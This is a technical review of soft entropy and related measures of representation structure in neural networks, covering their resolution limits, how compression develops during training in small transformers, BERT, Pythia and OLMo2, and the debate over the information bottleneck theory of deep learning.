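In the largest test, doubling the width of a normal distribution in every dimension adds 256 bits to its differential entropy. Soft entropy first scales every vector to length 1, so it gives the original and doubled distributions the same shares. Even without that step, soft entropy values computed with 100 points could not differ by more than 6.64 bits. The converted estimate can therefore follow the true value only through the widths, and its accuracy largely reflects how well they were chosen. Conklin warns that the conversion may introduce its own errors.

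The normal distribution is a further limitation because it is a single cloud, while the measures are meant to describe how vectors with different labels form separate or overlapping clusters. Conklin notes that mixtures of several normal distributions would be more like the vectors in a real model, but their entropy has no exact formula. Mutual information can still be tested without one. If a researcher generates k equally common clusters that do not overlap, the label carries exactly log₂ k bits, whatever the shape of each cluster, and the researcher can compare the estimate with that value. Moving the clusters together would then show how quickly the estimate falls. The thesis has something close to this in pictures of two to four coloured clusters, where the scores respond to overlap as expected, but those clusters have only two dimensions, far fewer than 4,096.

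The temperature has also changed since these tests, which multiplied cosines by 100. The scores then had a standard deviation of 25 in 16 dimensions and 6.25 in 256, so most of each vector's weight went to one or two points. The calibrated version is much softer, with a standard deviation of about 3. Conklin and colleagues cite the thesis for the claim that the estimator converges to the true entropy of a distribution, but good average results on normal distributions at a different temperature do not establish that. They are more careful about their own experiments, where they claim only to estimate a quantity useful for comparing models on the same data, not the entropy of a model's true distribution.

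### Checks on a language model

It matters more, then, whether comparisons hold up when the settings change. Conklin and colleagues repeated their analysis of OLMo2 7B's training with 50 reference points instead of 100. The exact values changed, but the overall pattern stayed the same, with the model first expanding its representations and then compressing them.

Mutual information was slightly lower with 100 points than with 50. This may simply be because Conklin and colleagues divide by log n. If the number of bits stayed the same, going from 50 points to 100 would lower the normalised value by 15%, because ln 50 / ln 100 is 0.85. They instead explain the drop by analogy with binning, where more bins can separate similar vectors, but splitting cells more finely can never lower a mutual information measured in bits.

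This check also barely changes the resolution. Under the calibration formula, the resolution is about 20 degrees with 50 points and 19 with 100. If the temperature stayed at its value for 100 points, the resolution did not change at all. As with bins, a convincing check would use a very different scale, here by changing the temperature severalfold.

Changing the text is a better test. Conklin and colleagues measured the same model throughout training, using text from C4 (the web crawl behind their main results), Tulu (a collection of instructions and responses) and MMLU (a set of exam questions). The two phases appeared in all three. Mutual information was higher on Tulu and MMLU, which they suggest may be because these texts are more specialised. The size of the score therefore depends on both the model and the text, so comparing scores from different datasets is of little use. The researchers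 also recomputed the results for three sizes of OLMo2, weighting every label equally instead of by frequency, and found the same two phases.

As more text was added, the estimates for single tokens, pairs and triples began to settle by 5,000 samples, half the number used. Estimates for four-token sequences were less stable because so many of these sequences are rare, and some of those estimates violated a bound that all true values must satisfy. Soft entropy does not solve the problem of rare labels, because a token that occurs once still gets the lowest entropy the blur allows.

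### A constant vector can hide everything

Adding the same vector to every representation loses no information, because subtracting it recovers the originals. But adding it can reduce both soft entropy and matrix-based entropy almost to their minimums.

Suppose four vectors of length 1 point east, north, west and south, and each has its own label. With the reference points and temperature of the worked example, their entropy is the full 2 bits and their mutual information with the labels is 0.95 bits. Adding (10, 0) to each gives (11, 0), (10, 1), (9, 0) and (10, −1). These all point within 6 degrees of east, and (11, 0) and (9, 0) point in exactly the same direction. The entropy drops to 1.06 bits and the mutual information to 0.003 bits.

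The same happens in wide layers. Suppose that each representation is the sum of a shared vector of length c and an individual vector of length 1. The individual vectors point in unrelated directions, all at right angles to the shared vector. The cosine between any two representations is then c² / (c² + 1), which is 0.9 when c is 3 and 0.99 when c is 10. A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of 8 degrees, well below the 19 degrees at which the method begins to distinguish directions.

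This is a practical concern because representations in language models often share a common direction. Conklin relates soft entropy to *anisotropy*, the tendency of representations to lie in a narrow cone, and reasonably presents it as a fast way to measure something similar. But if the average vector grows during training, the score will fall as though the model were discarding information, even if the differences between its vectors stay the same. Subtracting the average vector before step 1 would separate the two explanations, though it would require an extra pass through the data. A drop in the score that remains after this subtraction is much stronger evidence that the model is discarding information.

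### What is lost with length

In the worked example, the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0) got identical shares. If the first had belonged to "the" and the second to "bank", the soft entropy estimate of information about the token would have been zero, even though a single threshold on the first coordinate would separate the two vectors.

Conklin accepts that models encode meaning in a vector's length as well as its direction, and tried a version based on ordinary distances, but rejected it because it was slower and used much more memory. Conklin and colleagues add that cosines are standard in language research, and cite work suggesting that a vector's length mostly reflects how frequent a word is. This defence is only partly convincing, because frequency is itself information about which token occurred; a rare token, for example, can't be "the".

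Direction is a natural thing to measure in some parts of a network. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, applied soft entropy to networks that plan routes by choosing which stops to visit within a travel budget. At each step, the network computes a query vector and scores the possible next stops by how well they align with it. Lengthening the query scales the scores without changing their order, so the query's direction determines which stop ranks first. Zhang and colleagues state that the measure captures only how much the directions vary.

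### How much information 100 points can show

With 100 reference points, entropy is at most 6.64 bits, and blur lowers the practical limit for mutual information further. When the 100 scores have a standard deviation of 3, the nearest point typically gets a little under half of a vector's weight, and the ten nearest together get about nine-tenths. A single vector therefore has an entropy of a little under 3 bits. Averaging several vectors' weights cannot bring the entropy below the average of their separate entropies, so H(Z|X) cannot fall below the single-vector entropy on average, whatever the label. This limits mutual information to less than 4 bits, or a normalised score of a little under 0.6, even for a network that gives every token a clearly separate direction.

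Actual scores are far below this. The highest score for tokens among the open-weights models in Conklin and colleagues is 0.15. Multiplying by 6.64 gives 1.0 bit, averaged over layers. Read literally, 1 bit is enough to tell which of two equally large groups a token belongs to.

If a probe could always identify the token from its vector, the vector would carry all of the tokens' entropy, which is about 10.4 bits for the words of *King Lear*. This is the case at the very first stage of a language model, as long as each token has its own starting vector. Soft entropy with 100 points would still give less than 4 bits there, because its resolution is limited. A score of 0.15 therefore does not show that a model has lost most of the information about its tokens.

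The small number of reference points also limits what soft entropy can detect. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the softmax receives only 100 cosines. Any difference between two vectors that is at right angles to all 100 points has no effect on their shares, and such differences can lie in any of the 3,996 remaining dimensions. Random points usually pick up large, general differences in direction, but they are poorly suited to finding a small one that matters, such as a feature stored in a single direction that a later layer reads precisely.

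### What the score measures

Like a binned estimate, the soft entropy score for a label is the mutual information between the label and something derived from the vector, rather than the vector itself. Here, that is a reference point picked at random for each vector, with the vector's softmax shares as the probabilities. By the data processing inequality, the chosen point cannot hold more information about the label than the vector does. Apart from sampling error, a high score therefore proves that the vector holds the information. A low score can mean that the information is missing, stored in the vector's length, hidden by a component the vectors share, or too fine to detect at a resolution of 19 degrees.

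The score measures how much vectors with the same label share a general direction that distinguishes them from the rest. It is best suited to tracking one model through training on fixed text, where the limits of resolution stay the same across checkpoints and changes in the score are easier to interpret than its absolute values.

Entropy without labels supports even fewer conclusions. In the route-planning experiments, one training method left the network uncertain about its next stop for much of the route, yet its query vectors had comparatively low soft entropy, so the spread of vector directions is evidently different from uncertainty about what to do. Zhang and colleagues also point out that diverse vectors need not contain anything relevant to the task, so they measured mutual information with labels such as the remaining travel budget too.

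## How structure develops with training and model size

Conklin and Smith trained small transformers from scratch and measured the structure of their representations at intervals during training. Each transformer had a two-layer encoder, which turns a sentence into one vector per token, and a one-layer decoder, which writes the sentence's meaning in a formal language. The measures describe the encoder's vectors. The models were 64, 128 or 256 dimensions wide, and the results are averages over ten runs that differ only in their random seed.

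The models learned two tasks. In SLOG, they translated sentences into lambda expressions, a logical notation. In CFQ, they translated questions about films into database queries, with 100,000 training examples. Each dataset has a deliberately difficult test set, whose sentences follow the same grammar as the training examples but differ in ways that mean memorising the training examples is not enough. In CFQ, for example, familiar words appear in new contexts.

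### Words first, then contexts

On CFQ, the 128-dimensional model had learned its training data almost perfectly by step 1,000. Between steps 100 and 1,000, regularity and disentanglement rose for both tokens and parts of speech, so vectors for the same word moved closer together and farther from those for other words. Both measures fell for pairs of tokens over the same interval.

After step 1,000 the pattern reversed, but much more slowly. The overall entropy of the vectors declined, pairs of tokens became more distinct, and token regularity fell back. Accuracy on the difficult test set began to rise only about 10,000 steps after the model mastered the training data. On CFQ it never rose far, ending at 7.6%, compared with 27.8% on SLOG.

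These are the final values for the 128-dimensional model. All except the disentanglement scores are fractions of the maximum entropy. Regularity for pairs is the regularity a pair adds beyond that of the token.

| | Information | Variation | Regularity | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOG, part of speech | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.036 | 0.148 |
| SLOG, token | 0.957 | 0.850 | 0.107 | 0.353 |
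| SLOG, token pair | 0.957 | 0.754 | 0.097 | 0.373 |
| CFQ, part of speech | 0.953 | 0.936 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| CFQ, token | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.053 | 0.196 |
| CFQ, token pair | 0.953 | 0.837 | 0.063 | 0.241 |

Tokens and pairs together explain about 12% of the spread on CFQ (0.116 of 0.953) and 21% on SLOG. The remaining spread is between vectors that share the same two tokens. Conklin and Smith write that growing pair structure forces token regularity down, but the arithmetic doesn't require this. Since 88% of the spread on CFQ is unexplained, pair structure could have grown by reducing that remainder, without lowering token regularity.

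The tendency of token and pair scores to move in opposite directions may also be partly an artefact. If the training curves subtract token regularity from pair regularity, as the table appears to, then any rise for tokens lowers the pair score unless pair regularity before the subtraction rises too. Pair disentanglement is calculated without this subtraction and also fell early and rose late, so some of the pattern is real.

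The compression is small. Efficiency cannot exceed 1, so the 128-dimensional model, which ended at 0.953, lost at most 0.047 from its peak. If each coordinate had ten intervals, an efficiency of 0.953 would be equivalent to using about nine of them equally often (10^0.953 ≈ 9.0), far more than the two letters in the Morse code analogy.

To see whether training favours these structures, Conklin and Smith trained the 128-dimensional model on SLOG 100 times and correlated the measures with the loss, the error that training reduces. Between steps 100 and 200, runs with lower loss scored higher on all four token measures. From step 200 to step 600, they had higher token regularity and disentanglement, but from step 280 they had lower variation. The strongest correlation with loss was −0.71, for the disentanglement of parts of speech. For tokens, the strongest was −0.58. The correlations vanished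 after step 600, around when the loss approached its minimum.

Conklin and Smith conclude that the training objective selects for structure. It may, but the correlations could also arise because some runs learn faster than others. At step 300, a fast run will be ahead on loss and on everything else that changes during training, whether or not one causes the other. A better test would be to take runs with equal loss at some step and check whether the more structured ones improve more afterwards. The disappearance of the correlations is weak evidence either way, because once every run has nearly the same loss, there is little variation left to correlate.

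### The same measures in BERT and Pythia

Conklin used soft entropy to repeat the analysis on larger models, with 256,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and labels for tokens, pairs and triples. The BERT models come from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a release of 25 models with 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs. In these five runs, the representations of different tokens quickly separated into distinct regions of the space over the first 100,000 of two million steps. Token disentanglement then dropped, while disentanglement of pairs and triples rose for most of the remaining training.

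BERT shows the same move from words to contexts, but not the compression, as the overall entropy of its vectors fluctuated slightly with no downward trend. Conklin suggests that models trained on a single task may differ from language models in this respect, or that BERT's training ended too early.

Results from Pythia, a family of openly released models that predict the next token, make the first explanation less likely. Conklin chose the 410-million-parameter version because it is comparable in scale to BERT, and followed five training runs. The vectors bunched together within the first thousand steps, when the labels explained only about a quarter of their entropy. They then spread out again as token information grew. Over a long phase after that, the model separated contexts, and late in training the overall entropy fell significantly. BERT may have had the same early collapse, but its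 checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, which is too far apart to show it.

The thesis's captions describe these Pythia runs as two million steps long. That must be a slip, because van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) report in *PolyPythias* that each run has 143,000 steps and 154 checkpoints. They trained nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that learning followed much the same course whatever the seed or size. Probes for features such as part of speech began to improve at around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers whose loss suddenly spiked, so an average over five runs of that size could depend on which five were used.

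Except in the smaller models, the probes' accuracy on most tasks stayed level after step 10,000, although the vectors kept changing. A model whose token representations overlap more late in training has therefore not necessarily lost linguistic information.

Soft entropy falls when a vector common to all the representations grows, which could look like compression when there is none. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* by calculating *effective rank*, the exponential of matrix-based entropy, from the covariance of the vectors, which leaves out their average. Effective rank is 10 when the vectors vary equally in ten directions. In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in two sizes of OLMo2, effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, then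 grew two- to threefold, then shrank. They measured the last token of each text at the last layer, and found the same three phases at intermediate layers.

This is good evidence that the late compression in Pythia is not just due to a growing average. It supports the small transformers' results less strongly, because effective rank and dimension-wise entropy can change differently. For example, vectors with two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance have an effective rank of 2. Stretching one coordinate tenfold lowers the effective rank to about 1.06 but leaves the dimension-wise entropy the same, because its calculation rescales each coordinate to its own range.

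The two measures also give different results about which models compress. Li and colleagues found the late contraction across the Pythia sizes they studied. Conklin and colleagues tracked how much information the vectors carry about neighbouring tokens. They found the contraction in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia but judged that the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding near the end of training.

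The results also differ on timing. Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a model that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data, usually no more than five tokens long. Agreement peaked towards the end of the expansion, before compression began, whereas in the small transformers pairs of tokens became distinct during compression. Language models may learn short phrases before this is clear in their vectors, or parsers and language models may develop differently in this respect. Either way, it is too simple to say as a general rule that contexts separate as the space compresses.

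### What changes with size

Among the small transformers, wider models compressed more. They had lower regularity and disentanglement for tokens and parts of speech, but their token pairs were more distinct and they performed better on both tasks.

Conklin compared fully trained Pythia language models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose vectors ranged from 128 to 5,120 dimensions. Entropy rose steadily with model size when measured over whole layers, but when measured in blocks of 32 coordinates, it began to fall in the larger models and was nearly the same in the largest model as in the smallest.

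Conklin expected the rise in layer entropy, reasoning that a bigger layer should hold more information. But the estimator's fixed temperature would have caused a rise anyway, so the layer figures cannot show whether large models spread their vectors more widely. The block figures do not have this problem.

A large model could hold more information overall while using less variety in each block. Suppose each of the four blocks in a small model takes 16 equally common values, which is 4 bits per block and at most 16 bits in total. If each of the 160 blocks in a large model took only two equally common values, that would be 1 bit per block but up to 160 bits in total if the blocks varied independently. Neither of Conklin's measures can detect whether they do, because block entropy covers only one block at a time and layer entropy with 50 reference points cannot exceed 5.64 bits.

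In the block measurements, pairs and triples also accounted for a greater share of the entropy in larger Pythia models, while single tokens accounted for a smaller share and more was left unexplained. The shares are doubtful because the thesis weights rare and common labels equally, but the differences between models are more trustworthy because every Pythia model processed the same text. Using a calibrated temperature and frequency weights, Conklin and colleagues found the same contrast between small and large OLMo2 models, which makes this the best-supported effect of size.

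The Pythia models are not all at the same stage of development at the final checkpoint, although they all train for the same number of steps on the same amount of text. Van der Wal and colleagues found that test performance in most of the smaller models drops between steps 10,000 and 100,000, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model may still have been expanding at the end. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from differences in stage. Comparing entire training curves, or checkpoints with equal loss, would help to separate the two.

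### Width or depth?

Larger Pythia models are both wider and deeper, so Conklin separated the effects of width and depth using a grid of BERT models from *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019). One set varies width from 128 to 768 with 12 layers, and the other varies depth from 2 to 12 layers with a width of 768.

| | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entropy explained by context | Rises strongly | Rises less |
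| Token disentanglement | Falls | Falls |
| Disentanglement of pairs and triples | Rises | No clear change |
| Unexplained share | Rises less | Rises strongly |

Conklin suggests that deeper models may represent more abstract features of syntax and meaning, which labels for short sequences don't capture. This is possible, but the residual would also grow if the extra layers only made the vectors vary with distant words.

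The comparison also favours width. Width and depth both increase sixfold, but widening multiplies the parameter count by about 17, from 6.4 million to 110 million, while deepening multiplies it by less than three, from 39 million to 110 million. Widening also raises the number of attention heads from 2 to 12, because Turc and colleagues tied the number of heads to the width. A fairer comparison from their grid would be between the model with 4 layers and a width of 768 and the one with 12 layers and a width of 512. These have 53.4 million and 54.3 million parameters, so parameter count could hardly explain differences in their structure.

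Changes that affect structure more aren't necessarily more useful. Turc and colleagues found that extra depth helped small pre-trained models much more than extra width did when the models were trained to imitate a larger one.

### Do noisy updates cause the compression?

Conklin and Smith explain the later phase as growing robustness to noise. Training normally estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, from a small random batch of examples, so each update is the true gradient plus a random error. Early in training, the true gradient dominates. When the loss is near its minimum, the true gradient is tiny and the updates mostly change the parameters at random. If two inputs that need different outputs have vectors close to a boundary between those outputs, a small random change can push one across and raise the loss. Tight, well-separated clusters would withstand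 these changes, so training might gradually produce them.

The idea goes back to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who saw the gradient's average shrink relative to its random variation and linked this to compression in small classifiers. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* accepts that training has a noisy late phase but calls the connection with compression "less clear". The idea is consistent with the timing in the small transformers, where compression began once the loss was close to its minimum. It is also consistent with the greater compression in wider models, which have more room for redundancy. This evidence is circumstantial, because Conklin and Smith did not report how noisy their gradients were or show that the compressed models withstood disturbance better.

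Experiments on simpler networks count against the idea that noisy updates drive compression, though transformers could behave differently. If noise were the cause, compression should disappear in full-batch training, where every update uses the whole training set and the gradient is exact. *Learning in PINNs* (2024), a study of networks for physics problems, reports earlier findings that compression, where it occurred, came from geometric clustering and also appeared with full-batch training. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) cites critics who found that randomness in training does not contribute to compression.

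BERT is also hard to explain with the noise account, because its runs went through two million noisy updates without compressing overall. Conklin suggests that BERT was undertrained, which would fit the noise account if the loss was still falling fast enough for the true gradient to dominate the noise. This explanation works less well for a language model such as Pythia, which compresses even though its loss keeps falling slowly.

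Li and colleagues offer a rival explanation that does not depend on noise. They analysed a simplified model in which both the representation and the output scores are linear functions, trained by gradient descent to predict one of several classes. The model learns common classes first and gives them well-separated directions. The representation space then expands as the model's predictions for those classes become more confident. By the time the model learns rare classes, it has no spare dimensions for them. Because strong directions grow faster than weak ones, it encodes the new distinctions mainly along directions it already uses. Variance concentrates in those directions, and the effective rank falls.

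The contraction disappeared when Li and colleagues made all classes equally common, gave the model as many dimensions as classes, or replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error. Language models meet all three conditions for compression, since some tokens are far more common than others, the vocabulary has far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, and training uses cross-entropy. The small parsers may not, because database queries need only a limited vocabulary, which 256 dimensions might cover. The simplified model also predicts falling effective rank, but effective rank can fall without lowering dimension-wise entropy, as the stretched coordinate showed. The simplified model therefore explains Pythia better than it explains the results that prompted the noise account.

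In later stages of training, noisy updates do not always compress a model's representations. Li and colleagues tracked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as it was fine-tuned on example responses and then on human preferences. The effective rank of its representations rose throughout both stages, then fell when the model was trained on rewards for verifiably correct answers. What the model is learning evidently affects compression at least as much as the randomness of the updates does.

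It would be feasible to test directly on CFQ whether noise causes the compression. A researcher could copy a small transformer several times at step 1,000 and continue training each copy with a different batch size but the same learning rate and number of updates. A batch 16 times as large cuts the typical size of the random error in the gradient to a quarter, and with 100,000 examples it is practical to compute the exact gradient. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, would have to be off because it also adds noise. If noise causes the compression, the copies trained with exact gradients should compress much less, and copies with extra noise added to their gradients should compress more, as long as the noise is not strong enough to undo what they have learned.

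Robustness needs a separate measurement. At each checkpoint, the researcher could randomly change the parameters by as much as a typical late update does and record how much the loss rises. If Conklin and Smith are right, the loss should rise less as entropy falls, with the largest reduction in the widest models. Repeating both tests with the output tokens weighted equally would test the rival explanation, which predicts that compression will then weaken or disappear even if the updates stay just as noisy.

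## Compression and the information bottleneck

A network whose vectors move closer together late in training may be discarding detail it doesn't need or losing something useful. The *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 2000, provides a precise way to distinguish the two. Conklin and colleagues apply it to language models and conclude that these models learn an optimal compression of their training data.

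### Deciding what to discard

*Lossy compression* makes data smaller by permanently discarding part of it. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin's essay for general readers, gives the example of a phone photo that takes up 25 megabytes as raw pixel values but only 3 as a JPEG. The JPEG leaves out fine variations in colour that people hardly notice.

*Rate-distortion theory*, which also goes back to Shannon, gives the minimum number of bits needed when some error is acceptable. The *rate* is the mutual information I(X;Z) between the source X and its compressed form Z, and the *distortion* is the average error. For example, an exact record of fair coin flips takes 1 bit per flip. If 11% of the recorded flips may be wrong, half a bit per flip is enough in principle.

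Somebody has to decide which errors count. The designers of JPEG relied on what they knew about human vision. The information bottleneck relies on a second variable, Y, that the compressed form should help to predict. The best code is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

The first term, I(X;Z), is the *complexity* of the code, the information it carries about the input. I(Y;Z) is its *expressivity*, the information it carries about the output. One bit of expressivity offsets β bits of complexity. By the data processing inequality, expressivity cannot exceed complexity, so when β is at most 1, no code does better than one that discards everything. When β is very large, the best code keeps everything that helps to predict Y and discards the rest.

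Suppose a text contains four equally common words, "sunny", "bright", "dark" and "starry", each followed by "day" or "night". The next word is "day" nine times out of ten after "sunny" and "bright", and "night" nine times out of ten after "dark" and "starry". The first word carries 0.53 bits of information about the second.

| Code | Complexity | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| All four words separate | 2 bits | 0.53 bits |
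| "sunny" with "bright", "dark" with "starry" | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| "sunny" with "dark", "bright" with "starry" | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| All four words together | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The second code is as useful as the first and half as complex. It beats the fourth code when β is above about 1.9, because 1 − 0.53β is then negative.

In general, the best codes satisfy

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp( −β D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) )

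D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of Y given the input x and the distribution of Y given the code z. An input is more likely to get a code whose predictions resemble its own, so inputs that predict the same things about Y end up with the same code. The right-hand side depends on p(z) and p(y|z), which themselves depend on p(z|x), so a computer can solve for all three by starting from a random code and recalculating each in turn until they stop changing.

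The *information plane* plots complexity on the horizontal axis and expressivity on the vertical axis, so every code is a point on it. The best codes for the different values of β form a curve called the frontier, and no code can lie above it. As a network trains, it traces a path across the plane.

### Fitting, then compressing

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a trained network should approach this frontier. Conklin and colleagues also credit the pair with predicting the two phases of training. But Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who reported those phases in 2017, presented them as a discovery and called the second one surprising.

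For their main task, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained 50 networks from different random starting points to label patterns of 12 binary inputs. The inputs stood for points on a sphere, and a rule gave each of the 4,096 possible patterns a label of 0 or 1. (Conklin and colleagues describe the networks as trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, but for MNIST the 2017 paper examined only the gradients.) The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input over the thousands that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this second phase, *compression*, was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

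In their own experiments, compression sometimes removed relevant information too. Information about the label mostly kept rising during compression when the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, but it fell considerably when they trained on only 5%.

They knew the exact probability of every input and label, so they could also compute the information bottleneck frontier and compare the trained layers with it. The layers were very close to it. This was a demanding test of optimality, although the layers' measured positions depended on binning.

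### The dispute over compression

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed the claims that training has two such phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of training causes compression. They reproduced the original result with the original code. When they replaced the tanh activation function with ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, the compression disappeared. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they estimated information by adding assumed noise instead of binning.

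"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" (Saxe et al., 2018) attributes the compression seen in tanh networks to growing weights, which push the neurons' outputs towards −1 or 1. When the outputs are binned to estimate mutual information, nearly all of a neuron's outputs eventually fall into the two outermost bins, which can hold only about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading over more bins as the weights grow.

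They also found every combination of compression and generalisation:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network on the original task | Tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; linear network | Another linear network |

To test the third claim, they used full-batch training, which removes the randomness, and tanh networks still compressed about as much as before.

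One experiment in "On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" is more favourable to Tishby's idea. It trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's total information about the input did not fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while it was still learning from the relevant ones. A network can therefore lose information about irrelevant inputs without any compression showing in the information plane. This makes total information about the input a poor test of whether a network discards irrelevant detail. A better test would track the network's information about a feature known to be irrelevant.

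The argument continued on OpenReview, a website where researchers discuss submitted papers in public. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote a response to Saxe and colleagues that says "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". This response misses the main objection, which was to the choice of noise or bins itself. In the linear networks, Saxe and colleagues calculated the information exactly for a given level of noise, so a better estimator would not have changed the result.

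Other ways of measuring compression produced different results. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the measurement to the range of each layer's activity during training. They found compression in some ReLU networks, though not on average, and the order of the phases depended on the random starting weights.

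*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews this literature. Of the 20 entries in its main table, five report no compression and nine report mixed results. Geiger attributes this to studies measuring different things under the same name. Most of the estimates reflect geometry and fall when the vectors form clusters or shrink towards one point, so two studies with different estimators can reach different conclusions about compression without contradicting each other.

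The review also found little reason to think that networks need compression. Convolutional layers, the standard design for images, seem to keep all their inputs distinct throughout training, yet networks that use them generalise very well. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. He still considers the information plane useful as a picture of geometry, because it summarises a whole layer in two numbers.

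Soft entropy ignores vector length, so the objection about tanh is weaker against it. Geiger's wider point still applies, since soft entropy also measures geometry.

### Networks with finite information

One way out of the dispute is to study networks whose information really is finite. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks in which each neuron in the measured layers outputs only 0 or 1. They ran each of 125 set-ups three times. The set-ups used four datasets: the 12-input task from 2017, MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of objects). Most used *weight decay*, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, at one of ten strengths. Training lasted 3,000 epochs.

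One study measured compression as the percentage drop from a layer's peak information about the input to its average over the last 50 epochs. The drop was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments with weight decay. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer's information about the input ended only slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, as if the layer had reduced the images to about ten patterns, one for each digit.

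This is good evidence that networks can compress in the strict sense, without binning. It is weaker evidence that compression follows fitting. In all the examples Nothnagel and Geiger plot, complexity was highest in the first epoch, since random weights produce random patterns of zeros and ones. Their measure also counts any fall from the maximum as compression, however early. In one CIFAR-10 network, most of the compression came before the layer had learned much about the labels.

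They then correlated the final information about the input with accuracy on held-out images, across weight-decay strengths and random initializations. If compression improves generalization, the correlation should be negative.

| Result, by layer and type of network | Number of cases | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Less information went with higher accuracy | 4 | −0.76 (MNIST) |
| Less information went with lower accuracy | 12 | 0.86 (FashionMNIST) |
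| No significant correlation | 3 | |

Two of the twelve cases come from layers too wide for reliable estimates with the available data, but dropping them changes little. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that information can fall either because a network discards irrelevant detail or because strong weight decay prevents it from learning relevant detail, but complexity alone cannot distinguish these causes.

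The correlations depend partly on which strengths of weight decay the experiment includes. In one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy first rose and then fell as weight decay increased, while information about the input kept falling. Compression would therefore look helpful if only the weaker settings were tested, and harmful if only the stronger ones were. The layers have at most ten neurons, so the results do not show what happens in a language model. They do show that even genuine compression does not necessarily improve generalisation.

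### Language models in the information plane

Conklin and colleagues plotted language models in the same plane. They passed the same 10,000 samples of web text from C4 through checkpoints of OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

In a language model, the input at each position is all the text so far, and the output is the text that follows. Almost every long passage occurs only once, so each is shortened to a label. The input label is the current token alone, or the current token with the one, two or three before it. The output label is the same number of tokens after it. In "she read the fine print before signing", the two-token labels for the vector at "fine" are "the fine" for the input and "print before" for the output.

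They include more than one future token because errors in predicting later words also help shape the vector at "fine" during training. Later positions draw on that vector through attention.

As expected, the 7-billion-parameter model's vectors first gained information about both the input and the output, then lost information about the input for most of training. The second phase started at about the time the loss began to level off. With one-token labels, expressivity held steady while complexity fell, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had found, but with three- and four-token labels, both fell. The 32-billion-parameter model also expanded and then compressed.

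The smallest model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the supposed frontier. In SmolLM2, another family of open models, the version with 1.7 billion parameters expanded and compressed somewhat but did not approach the frontier either. Smaller SmolLM2 models showed little compression, though their available checkpoints start fairly late in training.

Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress a given amount of data. Results from Pythia complicate this, because the model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding. Conklin and colleagues respond that Pythia was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. In their account, this was too little text for the larger Pythia model to compress, but it made compression easier for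 the smaller one.

Both explanations are reasonable, but together they can account for almost any result, because a failure to compress can mean either that the model is too small for its data or that it has not trained for long enough. Dividing training tokens by parameters makes them easier to test. The Pythia model that compressed had about 210 tokens per parameter, and the one that was still expanding had about 43. The smallest OLMo2 had about 4,000, and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had about 6,500. If the explanations are right, models with ratios in between should compress well and models with ratios far outside that range should not, but four models from three families are too few to establish such a rule.

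Finally, Conklin and colleagues measured 75 finished open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Despite differences in size, data and training methods, the models clustered in much the same part of the plane, close to the supposed frontier, and were closer still with longer labels. They summarise a model's position by its *optimality*, expressivity divided by complexity, and treat a value of 1 as optimal compression. They also relate optimality to benchmark scores, which is a separate question from whether "optimality" is an accurate name for the ratio.

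The phrase "optimal compression of the internet", in one of their headings, also conflates two kinds of compression. Conklin points out in his essay that training turns tens of terabytes of text into gigabytes of parameters, so the *parameters* must leave out much of the training data. The information plane instead measures how much information the *vectors* for a passage carry about nearby tokens in that passage. A model could therefore score well on optimality even if it had memorised whole books in its parameters, or score badly even if it remembered very little.

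### The line and the true frontier

Optimality equals 1 on the straight line where complexity equals expressivity. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this line is generally looser than the true frontier, but in an appendix they describe the frontier as following the line until the code holds all the information that X has about Y.

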